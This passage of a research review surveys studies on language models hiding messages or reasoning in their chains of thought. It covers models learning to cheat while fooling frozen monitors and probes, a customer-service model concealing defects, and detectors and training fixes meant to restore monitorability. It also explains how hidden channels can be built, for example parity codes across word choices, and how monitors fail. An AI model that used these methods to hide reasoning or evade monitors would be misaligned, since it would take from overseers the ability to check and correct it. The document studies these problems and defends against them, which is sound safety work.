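If the false alarm rate stays the same, honesty earns the model more reward than cheating as long as the monitor catches more than 75% of the cheating. Training can push the catch rate below that level if the monitor's mistakes follow a pattern the model can exploit. To test this, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors whose mistakes were random. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training. A detector's error rate on text from before training therefore poorly predicts its performance during training.

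Heavier or more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better but increased the pressure on the model to learn what the monitor overlooked. Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal calculations instead of its text, flagged the answers. The model stopped shifting those calculations in ways that lowered the probe's score, but it still learned kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start.

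### Four behaviours with similar names

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer. A monitor can read both the CoT and the answer. Training under a monitor might change the CoT in several ways, which researchers have sometimes grouped as steganography.

| Behaviour | What a reader sees | Does the model calculate through the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated wording | Readable text that omits or rewords what the monitor penalises | Not necessarily |
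| Encoded reasoning | Text that makes no sense and doesn't try to look innocent | Yes |
| Hidden message | Innocent text | No, the model already has the information |
| Hidden reasoning | Innocent text about something else | Yes |

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a model penalised for its chain of thought can learn to conceal its intentions there while continuing to misbehave. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) report in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that Skaf and colleagues obtained encoded reasoning through training by reward in 2025. Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025) showed in *Hidden in Plain Text* that badly specified rewards can lead language models to send each other hidden messages.

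Skaf and colleagues called their result steganographic, but Schulz and colleagues don't, because the text wasn't disguised as something innocent. Schulz and colleagues use "steganographic reasoning" only for hidden reasoning, a definition they adapted from Roger and Greenblatt (2023), and they know of no earlier demonstration that meets it.

Reasoning hidden in readable text would damage monitoring the most. Some tasks take so many steps that a model has to write them down, so if the steps are missing from its chain of thought, a reader can infer that the model didn't carry out the task. If the model could hide the steps, that inference would be unreliable. Encoded reasoning is a smaller threat because a monitor can see that the text is unreadable.

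### How Schulz and colleagues compared them

Nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model. Schulz and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: training puts little direct pressure on the chain of thought, models have too little control over it, or the ability is hard to learn. Their September 2026 study tests the third.

The researchers asked models openly for the behaviour, so a lack of motive could not explain a failure. They also switched off the chain of thought and used the model's ordinary answer instead, which ruled out poor control over the chain of thought as a cause. Each model had to answer an ordinary request while working through an unrelated calculation, recording every intermediate result in its answer according to a fixed rule. To test hidden messages, the researchers supplied the values, so the model had nothing to calculate. To test encoded reasoning,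 they dropped the ordinary request.

One calculation was a running total. A language model can add up a short list of numbers without writing down the partial sums, so a right answer doesn't show that it used its text to calculate. The other was a shell game in which the model tracks a ball under five moving cups. Theorists believe that a model of fixed size can't do this over a long sequence of moves unless it writes down where the ball is.

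The researchers elicited the behaviours through instructions and examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning, and *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate correct examples. They mainly measured *encoding accuracy*, the share of intermediate values that could be read back correctly from the answer.

The monitor, another language model called GPT-5-mini, scored each answer from 1 to 10 according to whether anything in it seemed to serve a purpose unrelated to the request. In most of the reinforcement learning runs, a higher score meant a smaller reward. Schulz and colleagues counted answers that scored 3 or less as covert. When they tested the monitor, ordinary answers averaged between 1.0 and 1.5, and answers with conspicuous insertions between 7.0 and 9.9.

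### Messages in a hundred steps, reasoning not in 760

Several leading models could hide messages when given only instructions and examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash recorded 87% of the values correctly with an average suspiciousness of 1.2, whereas guessing would have given 20%. Essentially no model managed hidden reasoning that was both accurate and covert. The models typically got the first few values right and guessed the rest. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first values internally and then wrote them down, which amounts to sending a message.

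Reinforcement learning gave the same ranking. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the calculation was a running total with only two possible values, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Behaviour | Researchers supply the rule | Model designs its own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded reasoning | Near 100% almost at once | 98% within 100 steps |
| Hidden message | Near 100% within about 100 steps | 99% within 140 steps |
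| Hidden reasoning | 69% at step 760 | Between 54% and 59% from step 100 to step 280 |

The 69% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a model that got the first two of the five values right and guessed the other three would average 70%. In the final test, the first value was always correct and accuracy was close to chance from the third onwards. The average suspiciousness of the answers fell from 6.2 to 1.0, the lowest possible score, so the model had learned to avoid suspicion without learning to calculate through its text. The monitor's penalty can't explain this failure, because the model faced the same penalty when it learned to hide messages.

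Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that a model happens to try, so a model might fail because it never tries the right behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this by showing the model correct examples. Schulz and colleagues counted the training steps until encoding accuracy reached 95%.

| Model | Running total: message | Running total: hidden reasoning | Cups: message | Cups: hidden reasoning |
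|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Encoded reasoning took at most 200 steps. Hidden reasoning succeeded in six of the 11 combinations and took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Two of the five failures are weak evidence, because the researchers stopped training Inkling, and Qwen on the cups task, after only twice as many steps as messaging had needed, while Qwen took 20 times as many to succeed on the running-total task.

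That success also came suddenly. Qwen got no complete sequences right until step 4,300, and fewer than 10% right until about step 9,500. Within about 900 more steps, it got more than 90% right. Its accuracy on individual values had been rising slowly all along, but someone who checked only complete sequences would have had little warning.

### The exception: many arbitrary choices

The results were very different when the ordinary request was a packing problem. The model had to try many combinations of items, then report the most valuable one that stayed under a weight limit. It hardly matters which combinations the model tries, so it can choose them freely.

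Of the nine models tested, only GPT-5.5 managed hidden reasoning on this task from instructions and examples alone. It recorded all 24 values correctly and got the final answer right 92% of the time, versus 46% when it had to answer without writing anything down. With reinforcement learning on a nine-step version, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from chance to 100% encoding accuracy in about 20 steps, and its average suspiciousness fell from 3.3 to 1.2. Under supervised fine-tuning, the larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 99% by step 50. Messaging still reached 100% sooner, by step 25.

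Schulz and colleagues suggest that ordinary requests are difficult because the model must read back its last hidden value, work out the next one, record it, and write a sensible answer, all in a single pass through the network. In the packing problem, the places that hold hidden values require no other computation. This explanation fits the results, though the experiments weren't designed to test it. Image encoders similarly prefer textured areas, where many different pixel values are equally acceptable. The transcripts of AI agents also contain many arbitrary choices, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay particular attention to these choices.

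In the earlier experiments, the reward depended on every hidden value. Ordinary training would reward only the result, so the researchers repeated the packing experiment with a reward for the final answer alone. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed near chance for all 40 steps. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% on the final answer by step 30, and its encoding accuracy also rose to 100%, although encoding was not directly rewarded. Recording the intermediate values evidently helped the larger model reach the right answer.

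However, this model's prompt contained the rule, so the model didn't invent the channel. It also didn't hide the channel well. Its suspiciousness score averaged 5.2 and was still about 4 in the last steps, above the study's limit of 3 for covert text. The monitor's penalty applied throughout and the score was falling when training stopped, so a longer run might have ended differently.

### Checking that the model used what it wrote

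A correct series of hidden values could be a by-product of a calculation the model did internally. To test this, Schulz and colleagues changed one value in the model's text and let it continue. A model that relies on the text should carry the error forward, while one that calculates internally should return to the correct values.

In the two successful packing runs with reinforcement learning, 84% and 71% of the later values followed the error. On the running total, an error in the first value affected only 2.5% of Qwen's later values, while one in the fifth or any later position affected 80% to 95%. Qwen could apparently recalculate the first few steps internally but needed its text after that. The failed runs had broken down at about the same point.

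Nemotron-3-Super's success on the running total is more doubtful. Only 28% of its later values followed the error, while 43% returned to the correct sequence. Schulz and colleagues call the evidence from these tests good but not conclusive, partly because a model may behave unusually when someone has altered its text.

The one earlier sign of this ability came in 2025, when Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 did slightly better at a hidden calculation if instructed to disguise its steps. Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability and found a gain in two. About half of that gain came from extra information about the task in the instructions. The rest held up in a larger test, but they could not recover the intermediate results from the text at better than chance, so the models weren't storing them there.

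These results probably overstate what ordinary training would produce, because the researchers asked for the behaviour and usually rewarded every step. The leading models were tested only with prompts, so the results may also understate what the best models could learn. Within each method, the more capable model was the one that succeeded.

### Almost every monitor was frozen

In the image experiments, a fresh detector often reversed the encoder's apparent win. The equivalent here would be to retrain the monitor on the model's latest text. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) instead trains models to write reasoning that is easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues try to restore reasoning that earlier training had made less informative.

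| Study | Monitor | Did it change as the model trained? |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | GPT-4o | No updating reported |
| Skaf and colleagues | Fixed word patterns | No |
| Schulz and colleagues | GPT-5-mini with fixed instructions | No |
| Wong and colleagues | Existing language models, or probes trained beforehand | No updating reported |
| *Learning to Be Monitored* | One frozen model for training, three fixed monitors for testing | No |
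| Anwar and colleagues | Frozen model for testing | No |
| Mathew and colleagues | Oversight of the models' messages | Abstract doesn't say |

The abstract of *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, by Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues, doesn't mention an updated monitor either. It describes the abilities of models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning as "rudimentary".

These studies therefore test a detector that is outdated or had no relevant training. Anwar and colleagues started from a model that had learned to conceal cheating under pressure from a monitor. Their frozen monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating and raised false alarms on 2.9% of honest answers, for a P_e of about 51%. Tang and colleagues' outdated image detectors did about as badly, but newly trained ones caught most of the same images. A frozen monitor's failure doesn't show whether retraining would have led to a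 similar recovery.

Schulz and colleagues' low suspiciousness scores have the same limitation. Their monitor didn't know the rule for recording values, and they acknowledge that a monitor given the rule could read most of the hidden values directly. The messages weren't secure by Kerckhoffs's standard, which assumes that the monitor knows the method.

As of December 2026, no known study had retrained the monitor on the model's newest output while the model was learning. The closest is an experiment by Wong and colleagues, who used a probe trained on the output of three earlier, unmonitored runs. They repeated those three runs with the probe in place, then did seven new runs with the training data in a different order. The probe suppressed cheating in both groups. In the new runs, the model also shifted its internal calculations enough to lower the probe's score by an average of 0.32 on a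 scale from 0 to 1, which did not happen in the repeated runs. The probe was out of date once the model began to react, because the runs it was trained on had involved no penalty.

Switching to another existing monitor helps only a little. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the language model that served as monitor fell by 43%, while that of three others not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. More capable monitors tended to hold up better during training, even though all four had performed about equally well beforehand. The trained model solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly with GLM 5.1 as the monitor, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B.

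Retraining a monitor is also harder than retraining an image detector, because someone first has to establish which of the model's new answers involve misconduct. An image researcher already knows which images contain a message, since the encoder put it there. Wong and colleagues could identify the misconduct because they knew about the loophole in advance.

### What the laboratories report

Schulz and colleagues' other two explanations for the absence of hidden reasoning concern how companies train their models. OpenAI argues that reasoning tends to stay informative if training doesn't penalize it, because the model has no incentive to censor it and benefits from writing whatever helps it reach the answer. But both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally let reasoning text influence rewards.

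Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought (CoT) in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, counts this as at least the second independent incident at Anthropic and says it significantly reduces confidence in the model's reasoning as evidence of its intentions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model has sections on opaque reasoning and on "Goodharting", in which training towards a measure makes it less reliable.

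Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* covers OpenAI's disclosure that automated graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models during training. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had damaged monitorability, and Redwood mostly agrees with the analysis.

Evidence is mixed on how well models can control their chains of thought. OpenAI found that larger models have somewhat more control, but that control decreases as models think for longer or undergo more reinforcement learning. In one small model, it fell by a factor of more than ten during training. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling its reasoning text and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this "weak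 evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

None of this shows whether a leading model could learn hidden reasoning if its training rewarded it. Schulz and colleagues couldn't afford large reinforcement learning runs on such models, and they would like the laboratories' safety teams to try.

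## Detectors and training methods that answer back, 2026

Retraining a detector requires both covers and stego objects, but there is no reliable source of covers for a model's reasoning. If training has taught a model to hide steps in its chain of thought, nobody can be sure that a sample of its reasoning contains no hidden steps.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, describe the difficulty as circular, because collecting innocent reasoning requires first telling it apart from reasoning that hides a message, which is the detector's job. Reasoning from another model is a poor substitute, because ordinary reasoning varies a lot with the model and its training. Strange wording isn't a reliable sign either, since it can be a harmless leftover from training, and a well-made code would read normally.

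### Comparing two readers

In February 2026, Anwar and colleagues proposed testing what a text does for its readers. Suppose the warden suspects a letter but can't find anything wrong with it. He shows it to Bob and to a trusted clerk who is just as clever but doesn't know the prisoners' code, and asks both which night the escape is planned for. If the letter improves Bob's guess but not the clerk's, it contains something only Bob can read.

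The clerk's role is called the *sentinel*. In a chain of thought, one model is both the encoder and the receiver. It writes the reasoning and then uses it to answer.

The auditor chooses a question X with a known right answer and a way of scoring replies, such as accuracy. If Z is the suspicious text, then

usable information = best average score given X and Z − best average score given X alone

where "best" means the highest score that a reader of that kind could reach. The measure compares the two readers:

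steganographic gap = receiver's usable information − sentinel's usable information

normalised gap = 1 − (sentinel's usable information / receiver's usable information)

If the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap between their gains is 30 percentage points. Dividing that by the receiver's 40-point gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means the sentinel's gain is three quarters smaller than the receiver's.

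The gap can reveal even an encoder with D = 0, because the receiver still gets information from the text. But the auditor needs access to the receiver. A prison warden could hardly count on Bob to cooperate, while a company that suspects its own model can run that model as often as needed.

### The coin test

Anwar and colleagues checked the measure on a case with a known answer by training models to follow a coin through a series of flips. One version reasoned in ordinary words, a second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third had two codewords for each side. The versions then took turns as receiver and sentinel.

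| Receiver's codewords | Sentinel's codewords | Receiver's gain in accuracy | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 52 points | 4 points | 0.92 |
| Four | Two | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |
| Four | The same four | 52 points | 52 points | About 0 |
| Two | None | 50 points | 15 points | 0.70 |

The sentinel's gains of 4, 15 and 52 points are calculated from the other figures in their rows.

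The sentinel is missing two codewords in both the second and fourth rows, but the gaps are very different. The gap depends on how much the sentinel can infer, which has to be measured. Sentinels given more time to reason about the two-codeword texts narrowed the gap and stated the code correctly more often, so extra reasoning can sometimes let a sentinel catch up without retraining.

A sentinel without the code counts as a stale detector by the standards used for image encoders. The encoder also wasn't trained to defeat the measure, since its training didn't reward a small gap. The test shows that the measure produces sensible results when the code is known, but not how well it would work on a model trained to defeat it.

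### What the auditor has to know

The auditor has to ask the right question, but doesn't need the code, a key or a sample of innocent reasoning. Anwar and colleagues disguised reasoning with Rot13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and leaves digits alone. When the question was about the answer to a maths problem, the gap stayed near zero because the sentinel could still read the numbers. The gap rose sharply when the question was whether the text mentioned being under evaluation. They suggest asking a set of questions based on specific dangers.

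In a loan experiment, a model learned to summarise applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, and then to decide from the summary. An outside model predicted the decision from the summary just as well, with 88% accuracy, so the tone was readable to outsiders and the gap was not positive. But neither model could get anything useful from the summary when asked for the applicant's nationality. An auditor worried about discrimination might well have asked that question and missed the signal.

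The sentinel also has to be trustworthy and about as capable as the receiver. If it is weaker, a gap may only mean that the text was too difficult for it. But a more advanced sentinel isn't always better. When the receiver was a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write in cipher, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, perhaps because related models behave similarly.

Finally, the measure relies on the receiver doing its best. A model that recognised the test could answer badly on purpose to shrink the gap. Anwar and colleagues think this would be hard to do convincingly, because the model would have to match the performance of a sentinel it can't see, but they didn't test this. The measure would also miss a message that the receiver acts on only after the test.

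### Looking inside the model

Another way to detect a hidden message is to examine the *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) applies this to language models fine-tuned to take secrets from their prompts and hide them in ordinary-looking answers. A company might download such a model and run it on its own computers, believing its data is safe there. Detectors that examine only the text have trouble with these models because harmless fine-tuning can change a model's writing just as much.

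Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, developed the method further in June 2026. They put known secrets into prompts and trained a probe to recover them from the activations. The score for each layer of the network is

q = average of |cos(probe's estimate, true secret)|

where both the estimate and the secret are lists of numbers. The cosine is 0 when the two lists are unrelated and 1 when they point the same way. The unmodified model provides the baseline, and the threshold is a score that it would exceed only 5% of the time. To keep false alarms rare, the detector flags a model only if q is above the threshold on every layer tested.

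A linear probe and a small neural network each flagged four of five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They missed different models, so together they caught all five. Further training against such detectors then enabled all five models to evade both probes.

In the image experiments, a detector that failed this way was usually out of date. That doesn't explain the failure here, because Westphal and colleagues fitted their probes to the finished models. A larger neural probe made a difference for only one of the five models. The remaining option was to change the data used to train and test the probes.

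### Test data chosen by theory

A prompt's activations reflect both its subject and its incidental wording. "Could you help me fix my bike?" and "My bike is broken, any ideas?" have much the same subject but different wording. If the part that reflects the subject looks the same whatever the secret is, but the secret can still be recovered, it must be readable only from the subject and wording parts together.

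A coin flip can hide one bit in the same way. Alice flips a coin and writes down whether the result matches her secret bit. Neither the coin nor her note gives the bit away, but anyone with both can work it out. In the model, the incidental wording does the job of the coin, and a single flip can hide only one bit. Westphal and colleagues prove a similar limit for a simplified description of the activations:

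leak through the subject part ≥ uncertainty of the secret − variety of the wording − what the receiver fails to recover

All quantities are in bits, for a given subject. Each secret in the experiment was four typed characters, which gives about 81 million possibilities, or 26 bits. If the wording varied by only 10 bits and the receiver recovered the whole secret, at least 16 bits would have to show in the subject part.

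This suggests testing with prompts that hardly vary in wording. Westphal and colleagues used the template "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?" and changed only the bracketed words. They started with 250 of these prompts in a batch of 2,000 and increased the number until the whole batch followed the template. As the share grew, the scores of all five evasive models rose clearly above those of the unmodified models with both kinds of probe.

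The models still hid secrets almost as accurately as on ordinary prompts, so the test hadn't simply broken the channel. Even an unmodified model scored high when only the secret changed and the prompt stayed the same, so a test that restricts the prompts too much would wrongly flag unmodified models.

The restored detector was newly trained, and the encoder had no chance to adapt to it. Westphal and colleagues tested the final versions of the evasive models without training them further on template prompts. With such training, the theorem implies that there would still be a leak as long as the models kept hiding secrets on those prompts, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple probe could find it. They also studied only this kind of attack.

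### A reward for reasoning that predicts the answer

The methods so far improve the detector. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, first posted in February 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues propose changing what the model gains from its reasoning. Their reward is based on *mutual information*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Here it measures how much the chain of thought reveals about the final output beyond what the prompt already reveals.

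They prove that a monitor needs this kind of information. If the reasoning gives I nats of information about some property of the output, such as whether it cheats, then reading the reasoning can raise even a perfect monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I) over reading the prompt alone. With 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. The information isn't enough by itself, however, because a real monitor may be unable to read it.

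During training the model writes 16 attempts at each problem, each with its own reasoning and output. For each output, the estimate is

Î = ln(probability of the output after its own reasoning) − ln(average probability of the output after each of the 16 reasonings)

An output with a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% on average across all 16 reasonings scores ln 4, or 1.39. If all 16 predict it equally well, it scores zero. The maximum is ln 16, or 2.77. The training program doesn't need anyone to label outputs as honest or dishonest. It divides the score by the length of the output, multiplies it by a constant and caps the result before adding it to the other rewards.

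A model that describes an honest solution and then cheats tends to score badly, because the description barely helps predict the cheat. It can score better by describing the cheat beforehand or by carrying out the honest solution.

### Results under a frozen monitor

Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on programming, mathematics and the translation of mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. Each task had a loophole. In the Lean task, for instance, any statement that compiled earned full marks, even a trivial one unrelated to the original. A frozen monitor read the reasoning, and the model received a higher reward when the monitor detected no cheating.

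On the programming task, the monitor reduced cheating for about 400 steps. After that, the model went back to cheating, with reasoning that the monitor didn't flag. On the other two tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the monitor didn't affect the reward, so pressure from a monitor isn't the only thing that makes reasoning misleading.

With the mutual-information reward added, the model stopped cheating on the programming task and never started cheating on the mathematics task. On both tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as with a reward that used the true labels. The Lean task was harder. The table shows results from the start and end of training when the Lean task was repeated with another model, Gemma-4-12B-IT.

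| Rewards | Monitor's accuracy | Cheating | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 73% → 17% | 6% → 83% | 16% → 10% |
| Task and monitor | 68% → 2% | 6% → 98% | 16% → 1% |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 65% → 51% | 5% → 18% | 10% → 15% |

The last row is far better than the one above it, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor was wrong about 49% of the time, but only 18% of the answers were cheats, so at least 30% of its verdicts must have been false alarms.

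The monitor didn't learn while the model trained against it, so this is a test against a stale detector. It shows that changing the encoder's rewards can keep such a detector useful for longer. GPT-5.4-mini, a judge that had no part in the training, also found that the reasoning explained more of what led to the answer. On the programming task, its rating for this rose from 1.7 to 2.6 out of 4. It gave nearly full marks for readability to every version, including those that misled the monitor, so readable reasoning isn't necessarily informative.

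The reward needs careful tuning. When it was too strong, a small model solved fewer problems and wrote meaningless outputs that scored well. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also answered fewer mathematics problems correctly than it did when rewarded only for correct answers.

### Ways to earn the reward without being readable

A model could also try to earn the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this on science questions with a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. When they hinted in the instructions that predictable answers would be rewarded, the share of reasoning traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. The estimate rose by about a quarter, from 0.051 to 0.064. The model openly discussed exploiting the reward in only about 1% of attempts, and Anwar and colleagues consider the overall effect small. They argue that copying is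 a poor strategy when all 16 attempts reach the same answer, because every trace then predicts that answer.

A private code is a more serious problem for the reward. The probabilities in the formula come from the model itself, so reasoning that only the model can understand gets as much reward as reasoning that everyone can understand. In terms of the two-reader test, training on this reward increases the receiver's usable information without taking the sentinel's into account.

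Anwar and colleagues saw signs of this on simple equations, where they deliberately rewarded the model for confusing the monitor. Of five runs with a small model, one returned to clear reasoning. The run with the highest mutual information had the most obscure reasoning, though that model could no longer solve the equations. They suggest using another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, but haven't tried it.

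### Repairing a model after training

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, from October 2026, applies the reward in a separate stage after ordinary training, with no monitor and no task reward. Anwar and colleagues gave the same reward to all reasoning above the 75th percentile, so that training concentrates on less informative reasoning. They also added a penalty that limits how far the model can change the output that follows from a given piece of reasoning.

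The penalty uses the *χ² divergence*. For a piece of reasoning z and each possible output o, it is

χ² = Σ (new probability of o after z)² / (old probability of o after z) − 1

Suppose that after the same reasoning, the original model gives two outputs a probability of 50% each and the new model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 − 1 = 0.64. In the programming experiment, the target for the average divergence was 0.4. The model can freely change which reasoning it writes, but the penalty rises if it gives an old phrase a new meaning, which should discourage private codes.

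The programming experiment started from the model whose cheating a frozen monitor almost never caught.

| | Before repair | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that cheat | 86% | 11% | 27% |
| Correct answers | 11% | 21% | 49% |
| Cheats the monitor catches | 1.4% | 55% | 37% |
| False alarms on other answers | 2.9% | 20% | 3.9% |
| P_e | 51% | 33% | 33% |

The two repaired versions have the same P_e, but the one trained with the penalty solves more than twice as many problems and causes far fewer false alarms. With the penalty, the share of all answers that were undetected cheats fell from 85% to 17%.

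Much of this came from better behaviour. When Anwar and colleagues had the original model write code from the repaired model's reasoning, it solved 48% of the problems, compared with 12% using its own reasoning. The repair had mainly taught the model to write reasoning that leads to honest solutions, and the remaining cheats were also easier to catch.

A second experiment used a customer-service model that had learned to conceal product defects after reading invented documents about concealment and monitoring. After the repair, the model denied the defect in 25% of the cases that had one, down from 56%. The monitor caught 93% of the remaining denials, up from 40%.

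### Unseen tasks and costs

Anwar and colleagues also repaired a model that had learned to keep its reasoning short. Learning this had lowered its monitorability, a judge's combined rating for completeness and readability, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of science questions. They repaired the model on similar questions, then tested it on two kinds of task not used in the repair.

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Saving in length kept |
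|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 42% | 82% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 24% | 73% |

The benefit carries over to unseen tasks but is smaller. On AIME, the repair recovers less than a quarter of the loss and removes more than a quarter of the saving. It doesn't reduce accuracy on either unseen test.

Models with undamaged reasoning improved too. On three safety tests, two monitors and an activation probe predicted from partial reasoning whether a model's response would be safe. Their accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points. On a set of ethical questions, though, the reasoning became about twice as long, so a monitor would have more to read.

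The monitors in the repair experiments were frozen, and the models were not being trained to evade them at the time. That made the test easier for the monitors than in the February study, where the pressure to evade continued throughout. None of the damaged models reasoned in a private code, so the results don't show whether the penalty can prevent or undo one. Anwar and colleagues leave to future work whether the gains survive further training, including training under a monitor.

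## Searching for a channel and closing one: what each costs

Repairing a model's reasoning doesn't stop later training from producing another way to hide information. A simple argument suggests that, in text, the side looking for such channels will always have the easier job:

1. The searcher needs only one channel that the blocker has missed.
2. The blocker has to close every channel.
3. Text can express the same thing in an enormous number of ways, and any choice between them can carry information.

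This argument implies that training should find new channels faster than anyone can close them. The first and third premises are largely right. But the argument leaves out what else the searcher needs, and the second premise doesn't account for ways of closing many channels at once.

### Counting the channels

Suppose a writer can choose between two equally good wordings, such as "big" and "large", at each of 30 places on a page, and no choice affects another. The page then has 2³⁰ possible versions, or about a billion, so it can carry 30 bits to a receiver who knows the code.

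An encoder that exactly matches a model's ordinary output can hide, on average, no more bits than the entropy of that output. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured this entropy for Llama 2, a small language model. Answers to varied instructions averaged 783 bits in about 1,270 characters, and answers to maths questions averaged 521 bits in about 810.

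There are also about a billion possible codes for sending one bit on the page with 30 choices. The sender can pick any group of the 30 places and use the second wording there an even number of times for 0 and an odd number for 1. If the group has at least two places and the wording is otherwise random, the wording at any single place is independent of the bit, so even a watcher who knows the bit can't find the code by checking places one at a time.

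But all of these codes rely on the same 30 choices. If someone remakes every choice at random before the receiver sees the page, every code fails, including those nobody has thought of. Remaking only some of them also helps. A remade choice comes out wrong half the time, so if the rewriter remakes a share r of the choices, each one reaches the receiver wrong with probability e = r/2. Information theory then limits each choice to

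1 + e × log₂ e + (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e) bits

| Share of choices remade | Most that 30 choices can carry |
|---|---|
| None | 30 bits |
| 50% | 5.7 bits |
| 90% | 0.2 bits |
| All | 0 bits |

The blocker can therefore limit the channels without finding them, even channels that use methods that match a model's word probabilities exactly.

### What the searcher needs besides a channel

A code works only if the receiver knows it. A model that reads its own reasoning is its own receiver, but two models have to learn the same code, and later training can erase it. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports a test on models that had learned to hide information in their answers. At first, 96% of the hidden bits were correct. Accuracy fell to 65% after ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,500 harmless examples, and to 50%, the same as guessing, after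 7,000.

If the errors are random, the searcher lost more than 90% of the channel's capacity when accuracy fell from 96% to 65%. The formula above gives 0.76 usable bits per hidden bit at 96% accuracy and 0.07 at 65%. The fine-tuning didn't reward the hidden channel, though, and training that continued to reward it might have preserved it.

The searcher also needs a reward that can guide the search. If the reward comes only when all 30 bits arrive, a receiver that guesses will earn it about once in a billion attempts. Rewarding each correct bit gives the model useful feedback on almost every attempt. Even with such rewards, Schulz and colleagues' model learned to hide messages but not to hide reasoning.

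Showing a model worked examples is more direct, but it doesn't always work. Roger and Greenblatt used 2,000 examples to teach GPT-3.5-Turbo a simple code for one intermediate result. In two of six runs, the model didn't learn to use the code accurately.

Finally, the channel has to carry enough information for its purpose. Computer security engineers have used this requirement against hidden channels for decades.

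### Limiting what a channel can carry

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from leaking that data to the program's owner. Blocking the program's access to files and messages isn't enough. It could encode data in the bill for its services, because the owner gets a copy. It could also vary how much it calculates and how often it uses the disk, and another program on the same computer could measure the changes in speed. Lampson called routes like the second, which nobody intended for communication, *covert channels*.

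Lampson's first solution was to list every channel and block each one. He thought the number was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all. The operating system could disguise a program's effect on speed by slowing it down or adding pointless disk requests, but this might take a lot of resources. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested a less demanding option, to "bound the capacity of the covert channels". According to a Purdue University lecture, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that fully closing covert channels seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty.

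In 1985 the US Department of Defense put numbers on acceptable leakage in its criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. It considered more than 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. A later guide in *The Rainbow Books*, the series that includes the Orange Book, summarises the suggested policy:

| Capacity of the channel | Suggested response |
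|---|---|
| Below 0.1 bits per second | Ignore it |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Eliminate it if possible, otherwise audit its use |
| Above 1 bit per second | Eliminate it if possible, otherwise reduce it to 1 bit per second or less and audit its use |

Engineers could reduce a channel's capacity by delaying the operations it relied on or by assigning identification numbers at random instead of in order. The guide questions whether the same thresholds suit every system. At 0.1 bits per second, a 64-bit encryption key that might stay in use for eight hours would leak in under 11 minutes. But in a system with 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each, a channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour, which the guide treats as negligible.

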